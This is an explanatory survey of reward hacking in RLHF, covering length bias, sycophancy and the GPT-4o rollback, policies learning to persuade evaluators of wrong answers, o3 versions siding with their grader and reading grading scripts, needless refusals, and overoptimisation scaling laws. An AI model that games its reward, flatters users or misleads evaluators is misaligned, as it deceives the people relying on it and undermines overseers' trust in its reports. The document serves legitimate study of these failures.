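Suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and each extra token adds an undeserved 0.002 points. The covariance between length and undeserved reward is then 0.002 × 50² = 5. With $\eta = 0.1$, the average response grows by half a token per step, or 100 tokens in 200 steps, if the spread of lengths stays the same. A bias too small to notice in any single comparison can change the policy considerably. The growth in response length under ordinary PPO in the phone-assistant experiment is a likely example.

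Flattery is easy for a policy to find for the same reason. Public reward models prefer answers that agree with a user's misconception for a substantial share of prompts, and an ordinary policy sometimes gives such answers without being seeded to do so. If it does so in 20% of responses to such a prompt, flattery is more than a thousand times as common as the 14 patterns were in Lyu and colleagues' unmodified policy.

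### Persuading people without being right

Some errors come from the evaluators, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce those errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied this using questions and programming problems whose correct answers the researchers knew. The policy was trained on an imperfect reward and learned to persuade human evaluators even when its answer was wrong.

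To test whether the original reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on a perfect reward, which a policy earned only if it answered a question correctly or, for programming, if its code passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the perfect reward did not encourage good explanations, so they were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure.

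A policy can therefore become more correct without winning more approval, and it can win approval for wrong answers if persuasive answers earn more reward. Because this weakness is in the people who judge the answers, PPO should exploit it as readily as any other algorithm that optimises their approval. Similar people evaluating the finished model would also tend to miss the resulting errors, since they would make the same mistakes.

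### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

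A small change in the weights of reward signals can reverse what training reinforces. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 90% and 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points lower overall. At 70% and 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common. OpenAI published neither its weights nor its algorithm. It described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the new signal while keeping the other changes.

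The evaluation shared a weakness with the reward. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured, among other things, how often they clicked thumbs up and which answers they preferred. These users seemed to like it. The offline tests also looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

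### Particular tricks or a general aim?

A policy could learn to write "{" just by repeating what earned reward, without any representation of the judge. A more capable model might learn the broader strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing it. Fixing a flaw should stop the first kind of model from exploiting it, but the second kind would look for another flaw.

A model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's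 documents reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts the style its grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

Describing only the grader would not have been enough, because models in early trials inferred that the authorities probably liked the same things. A change in behaviour could therefore still have been an attempt to please the user. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

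They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. One test forced the model to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
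| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke about as many promises before it read any documents, but believing that its grader rewarded honesty was now enough to stop most of this behaviour. Tests of coding style count against the explanation that the late version just absorbed the documents better. Over the same run, the model became more likely to side with the grader, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

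Training on specific exploits may also strengthen the general tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also report that versions of o3 sometimes searched for and read the grading script. This is close to the adversarial behaviour that researchers had thought 2022 models were incapable of.

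The result may not hold for every model. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to produce the tendency.

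The variety of training tasks could explain some of the difference between models. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out very rare. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with its own trick, and one task comes up at each step. Each trick is reinforced about once every 100 steps, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced at every step. If each reinforcement increases a strategy's probability by 10%, the general strategy can start 1,000 times rarer than any trick and overtake them all in about 73 steps. With only one task, both would grow at the same rate and the trick would stay ahead.

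Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns this kind of reasoning into a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use it to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits and address the cause. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines, but measuring why a trait spreads does not by itself show that varied training made o3 seek reward.

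None of this evidence comes from PPO with an ordinary learned reward model. The argument about variety doesn't depend on the algorithm, and a reward model for general chat scores a very wide range of prompts, which should favour a general strategy. But a policy trained with such a reward model gets no description of it and sees no grading script. The policy would have to use what it learned in earlier training to infer which answers the reward model scores highly, and simple habits such as writing longer answers may earn most of the available reward before it works this out.

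## How does true quality change as optimisation continues?

A policy trained on an imperfect reward often improves at first and then gets worse, while its proxy reward keeps rising. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured this rise and fall and fitted equations to it. Such equations let a developer estimate where quality peaks and how much quality a run loses by stopping before or after the peak.

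### The gold reward experiment

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Two smaller models did barely better than guessing, so the researchers left them out. The labels contained no random errors, so any gap between proxy and gold scores came from what the proxy had failed to learn.

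The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. PPO, with mostly default settings and no KL penalty, changed the policy's weights. Best-of-n left the weights alone and kept whichever of n sampled responses had the highest proxy score. Selection also shifts the distribution of responses, so best-of-n has a KL divergence too, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated as

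$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that response had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a remark about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts vary this much, so the curves show averages over many prompts.

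### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The average gold score, measured from the initial policy's score, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the gains erode.

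The square root appears because KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and moving it by two gives 2 nats. Each equal step towards higher scores therefore adds more KL than the last.

The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the PPO formula. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the PPO formula after seeing all the data, although a fit to the early part of the runs predicted the rest reasonably well.

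To find the PPO peak, set the derivative of the gold score to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, or 20 nats, where it reaches 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79. It returns to its starting level at $d = e^{2.5} = 12.2$, or 148 nats, and turns negative after that. Best-of-n would need more than a billion samples per prompt to reach 20 nats.

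The two formulas also give the share of the peak gain that survives when optimisation stops too early or too late. These shares are the same for any positive $a$ and $b$:

| KL at the stopping point | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the KL at the peak | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the KL divergence in the PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time. A run that continued for twice as long as it took to reach the peak would keep about 61% of its best gain, and one that stopped halfway to the peak would reach 85% of that gain.

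The PPO formula can't be exact, since its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which fixes the slope, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods, all of which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The PPO formula fitted their results well when they used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential.

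### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. With the policy and the data held fixed, the same value of $a$ fitted the PPO results at every reward model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09. The researchers attribute the $b$ term mainly to the reward model's mistakes on responses unlike its training data, so they interpret its decline as greater robustness in larger reward models.

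More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the constants followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data made little difference. A reward model that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Surprisingly, larger reward models didn't need fewer comparisons to do noticeably better than chance. The researchers mention that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this.

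They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally hard to overoptimise, whatever their size and amount of data. Their results weakly supported this, but it doesn't seem to hold for reward models that differ only by chance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several 44-million-parameter reward models in the same way, and the one with the highest held-out loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were. Held-out loss may therefore help a developer choose a model size or a dataset, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust a particular reward model.

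Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the reward model faster. The researchers tried only two policy sizes, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

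The last sweep varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the run settle at a lower KL divergence, but the gold score at any given KL stayed the same, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to PPO's hyperparameters. Different settings might also change the trends in their other PPO results.

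### Why KL doesn't measure optimisation on its own

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the initial policy would write, while PPO changes the policy repeatedly, with each change building on the last. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the reward. Switching from "for example" to "for instance", for instance, increases KL without changing quality. But a small, well-aimed change could alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

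KL is therefore useful only for comparing runs of the same method. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to get the same early improvement in gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

### Later PPO runs and repeated retraining

Other groups have since reproduced the rise and fall with open models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Ordinary PPO again raised the proxy reward while the gold reward fell.

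Dai and colleagues also investigated why the proxy stopped working. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that was implausible at that point, judging by the reward model's training data. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. The proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time when comparing supported responses, but only 58.1% of the time for unsupported ones, which is not far above chance. This supports the view that the decline comes mostly from responses the reward model was not trained to score.

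If the policy's new responses are the problem, developers can label some of them, retrain the reward model and continue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derived what this should achieve. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and distances add up. Each round then gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

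$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gain. In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 4.48$ from 1.79 to 4.28. Stopping each round at its peak would quadruple the best possible gain, which is hard to believe.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with PPO. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main proxies had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. It stayed positive in later rounds when each round restarted from the supervised fine-tuned policy, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

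The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Using only the newest comparisons also reduced the collapse, so fresh responses helped even without a larger dataset. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly, because a policy that had already overoptimised rarely recovered. Restarting was safer in these experiments, although the formula assumes that each round builds on the last.

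### How much gain can the comparisons support?

The OpenAI paper found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move up to $K$ nats from the reference model, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

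More optimisation helps only while $K$ is below about $\log M$. Beyond that point, further gains need more data.

The theory treats alignment as choosing from a large set of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$. The only information about the rewards comes from the comparisons. Two separate limits apply to $\Delta$, the average gain over a policy that uses no information about the rewards.

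The first limit comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity under a new distribution by the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the old distribution. If the old policy ignores the rewards, the inequality gives, for any positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) had already proved an upper bound of this kind for any reward whose extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. The bound can be higher for rewards with heavier tails.

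The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no evidence about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best it can do is find the highest reward among the relevant responses that labellers have compared, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits apply at once, so

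$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\; \log(1+2pM)\big)}$$

To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. These comparisons give a full ranking of the set, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant response. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win is good enough once the set is large.

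Suppose $p = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$. With 100,000 comparisons, the data limit is $\log(2001) = 7.6$ nats and the ceiling on the gain is 3.90. With a million comparisons, the limit is 9.9 nats and the ceiling is 4.45. Ten times as much data therefore raises the limit on optimisation by only about 2.3 nats and the ceiling on the gain by 14%.

In this theory, optimising past the data limit increases KL, but the gain in gold reward levels off instead of falling. This is because the proxy is the average gold reward given the comparisons, so it doesn't overrate responses on average. A neural network proxy isn't guaranteed to have this property, which is why gold reward in the OpenAI curves falls after its peak. The earlier law describes how gold reward changes before and after the peak, and the new law describes how high the peak can be.

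### Testing the law on data

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and exponential tilting, and recorded the highest average gold score reached. Tilting weights each response in a fixed pool in proportion to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the response's proxy score and a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly.

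A repeat of the test on the two smaller proxies used labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of these differed from the clean labels. Most of the flipped labels would have been in pairs with similar gold scores, so they should do less damage than flipping a third of all labels at random.

For each setting, the researchers fitted straight lines relating the highest gold score to several functions of $M$. The table shows how much of the variation each function explained under tilting ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

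| Proxy | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Clean | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit reached 0.989, and best-of-n gave similar results throughout. Returns clearly diminish faster than $\sqrt M$ would imply. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker, because $\log M$ only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and its square root is almost linear in $\log M$ over that range. With the smallest proxy, the two functions fitted about equally well.

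The tests also don't show whether more comparisons per prompt would help as much, because the researchers kept 300 comparisons per prompt and added prompts instead. They recorded only the highest score at any level of optimisation, so the fits test the $\log M$ part of the law but not the switch from one limit to the other. They also didn't train a policy with PPO or any other algorithm. Tilting reweights responses that the reference model has already written, whereas PPO can produce responses that the reference model would almost never write, which the proxy judges least accurately.

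### Choosing a stopping point

The two studies suggest that setting PPO's KL budget to $\log M$ would be a mistake. The first-round reward models in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues learned from about 1,000 comparisons, for which the theoretical limit is at most 7.6 nats, yet PPO's gold score collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. Much of PPO's KL comes from changes that don't affect quality, so a limit derived for an ideal policy is a poor guide to when a PPO run should stop. The limit's slow growth with the amount of data probably does apply to PPO, so ten times as much data from the same source is unlikely to justify ten times as much training.

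A stopping point from one model may not suit another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that the amount of KL PPO used varied with model size. Stopping at a set proxy reward is no safer. Dai and colleagues tested a version of PPO that held the proxy reward near a threshold, and the gold reward kept changing.

The most reliable approach is to save checkpoints and have trusted raters, who had no part in producing the reward, compare them. Few checkpoints are needed, because the PPO curve is nearly flat around its peak. If a developer saves one each time the KL divergence doubles, the one nearest the peak keeps at least 98% of the best gain, assuming the formula holds. If raters can't separate two checkpoints, the earlier one is the better choice, since the decline gets steeper as training continues. Early checkpoints matter too, because in DPO and the two related methods,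 many runs with weak KL constraints peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

An automatic warning of reward hacking could reduce the number of ratings needed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting model did better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper also used GPT-4 elsewhere to help identify reward hacking, so human ratings would have been a stronger test.

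### What synthetic gold rewards leave untested

A gold reward model's scores are correct by definition, so none of these curves measure the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their work. The gold and proxy models may also share blind spots because they are similar networks, which would make the proxy look safer than it is.

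The consistency of gold labels also affects whether a decline appears. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared three sources of labels for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: crowdworkers, GPT-4 with a single prompt, and a mixture of 13 simulated labellers with 25% of their choices flipped. They optimised with PPO, best-of-n and a third method. With the crowdworkers and the noisy mixture, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they did not fall, so a researcher using only those labels would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer.

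Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels caused part of the decline by making the reward model worse. Label noise can't be the whole explanation, since policies overoptimised the OpenAI proxies even though these were trained on perfectly consistent labels. Cleaner labels may just delay the decline until after most experiments end. Consistent with this, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found hardly any overoptimisation with best-of-n until 25% label noise was added, whereas PPO could optimise further. Curves from clean gold labels may therefore show true quality peaking later than it would with a reward model trained on ordinary human comparisons.

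Only a little of the curve has been checked against real human ratings in a way that allows prediction. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used responses that several people had rated and predicted how much the average human rating would rise if responses with higher proxy scores received more weight. Their formula has the same shape as the best-of-n law:

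$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{\text{KL}} + B\,\text{KL}$$

The constant $A$ is $\sqrt 2$ times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at 0.1 nats. The second term corrects for the quality of the responses with the most extreme proxy scores, and a negative $B$ means the gains have begun to level off.

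On a set of human-rated summaries, the formula's predictions at a KL of 0.1 nats were off by 0.017 rating points on average, against a typical gain of 0.215. When Choi and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, its gain, as scored by a second reward model, was about half what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL. Their main tests of the formula stopped at 0.1 nats, though some went up to 0.2, which is about the KL from choosing the better of two responses.

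## Do larger models exploit a faulty reward more?

A larger policy might exploit a faulty reward more because it can find flaws that a smaller one would miss, or less because it can earn the same reward by answering well. Making the reward model or AI judge larger, by contrast, should leave fewer flaws for the policy to find. Some researchers expect hacking to get worse once the policy is more capable than its judge.

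### Sudden failures in simulated tasks

The best-known evidence that capability makes hacking worse comes from simulated tasks, not language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the policy and critic networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases it fell suddenly at some size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

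In one traffic task, the policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depends on average commute time, but the proxy reward uses average speed. Small networks merged the car, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the other traffic never had to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and would have to slow to 27 to let the car in. The average speed of all 21 cars is 27 if the car merges and 28.6 if it stops, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward even though the car's passengers are stuck.

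All four sudden drops came from the traffic and COVID tasks, the only ones that used PPO. But two of the six flawed rewards in those tasks did no harm at any model size. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks earned more true reward because they flew better. In another version, larger networks did no harm but longer training did, so size and training time aren't interchangeable.

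The policy and critic always grew together, so the experiments can't show which one caused the drops. A better critic could contribute, since it identifies more accurately which actions lead to undeserved reward. These networks also lacked the broad prior training of a language model, which may be able to do a task properly before reinforcement learning begins.

### When a larger model can also earn the reward properly

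Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in models that read images and text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters with GRPO. For each question about an image, the model had to either answer or refuse the request as unsafe. An outcome-only reward mainly checked whether the model had refused when it should. An answer-aware reward also gave points for using words from a reference answer. A separate 235-billion-parameter model judged which responses were reward hacking, such as needless refusals.

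| Policy size | Hacking, outcome-only reward | Hacking, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, but hacking didn't disappear. Under the outcome-only reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses below those of the same model before reinforcement learning. Under the answer-aware reward, this figure was 26.4%. For the smallest model, switching to the answer-aware reward cut hacking by 17 points, while making the model 16 times larger cut it by 24 points.

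The scoring rule may explain why size helped. The outcome-only reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gave 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing. A model unsure whether a request is risky should therefore refuse whenever the chance of risk is above one third. About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell them apart from harmless ones would do best by refusing everything, averaging 0.12 points. A model that could always tell them apart would average 2.04. Larger models can probably distinguish the two more often, so they gain less from needless refusals.

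Model size shouldn't help if good answers earn no extra reward. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request. GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, another method without a critic, the rate stayed at 67% to 68%. But with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, so the effect of size also depends on the algorithm. None of the runs used PPO.

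Larger policies can also produce better answers without exploiting the judge any less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, with a weak AI judge for medical answers, the undeserved share of newly awarded credit rose by about 25 percentage points for each policy size tested (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). The larger policies still scored higher with stronger judges.

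### What larger models gained from RLHF in 2024

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison that used PPO, measured gains in ability instead of reward hacking. It trained GLM4 models of 9 to 200 billion parameters on chat, mathematics and code. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The largest policy probably started with higher scores and had less to learn from the same reward model, so its smaller gain doesn't show that it exploited the reward more.

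For the 9-billion-parameter policy, the researchers also varied the size of the reward model and the number of responses to each prompt. The table shows average scores on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 50.7.

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
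| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Using the larger reward model and sampling more responses per prompt each helped a little. Most of the gain from extra responses came from going from one to four. PPO and GRPO ended with almost the same results, but PPO's reward rose more steadily, while GRPO moved further from the starting model and lengthened its responses more. Hou and colleagues had to shrink negative rewards to stabilise GRPO, and their version of PPO also normalised rewards within each group of responses, so the two algorithms were more alike than usual.

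On AlignBench, a test of chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference labels. If so, a larger reward model helps most when the labels are reliable, as they are in mathematics. With more training prompts, the reward kept rising after most test scores had levelled off.

### Models that reason before they answer

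A model can become more capable without gaining parameters, for example by reasoning before it answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one that wrote out its reasoning first and one that answered directly. They planted a flaw in an ordinary reward model by adding 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to any response that contained the word "absolutely". Their main experiments used GRPO, and this one appears to have done so too. The table shows how many responses contained the word.

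| Training step | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model exploited the flaw about 30 steps sooner. Its rate rose from 15% to 96% between steps 40 and 70, and the direct model's rate rose almost identically between steps 70 and 100. Reasoning seems to have affected when the rapid rise began, but not how fast the rate rose or how high it got. The direct model used the word more often at the start, so anyone judging by the initial rates alone would have expected it to exploit the flaw first. The paper reports only one curve for each model, so chance differences in the early responses could explain some of the delay.

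With the ordinary reward model, both versions wrote answers about 170 words longer than before. The direct model added more bullet points, while the reasoning model more often praised its own answer or closed with a line meant to keep the user talking. A developer who counted only bullet points would have concluded that reasoning made the model safer.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may also make models more likely to exploit flaws in new tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after such training. In every pair, the trained model exploited flawed task instructions or scoring more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

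### Is it the judge or the gap?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) examined a claim by Kenton and colleagues that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. To find out whether this gap matters more than the judge's quality, Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

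| Judge | Policy | False-positive rate, start → late in training | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

Policies fooled larger judges less, while the size of the policy had no consistent effect. The judge's size relative to the policy does not seem to have mattered most. The 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger one. Yet the 3-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 steps for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

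Judge size was less predictive when the judges came from different model families. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the false-positive rate covered 37% to 85% of that distance. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study doesn't show what happens when a policy is far more capable than its judge.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, came closer to that case in creative writing. They trained Qwen3 policies with online DPO, which samples new pairs of responses throughout training and learns from a judge's choices. A separate 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. When the training judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before its verdict, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their best gold rating near the end of the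 roughly 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of the four, but it did so earliest, around step 130.

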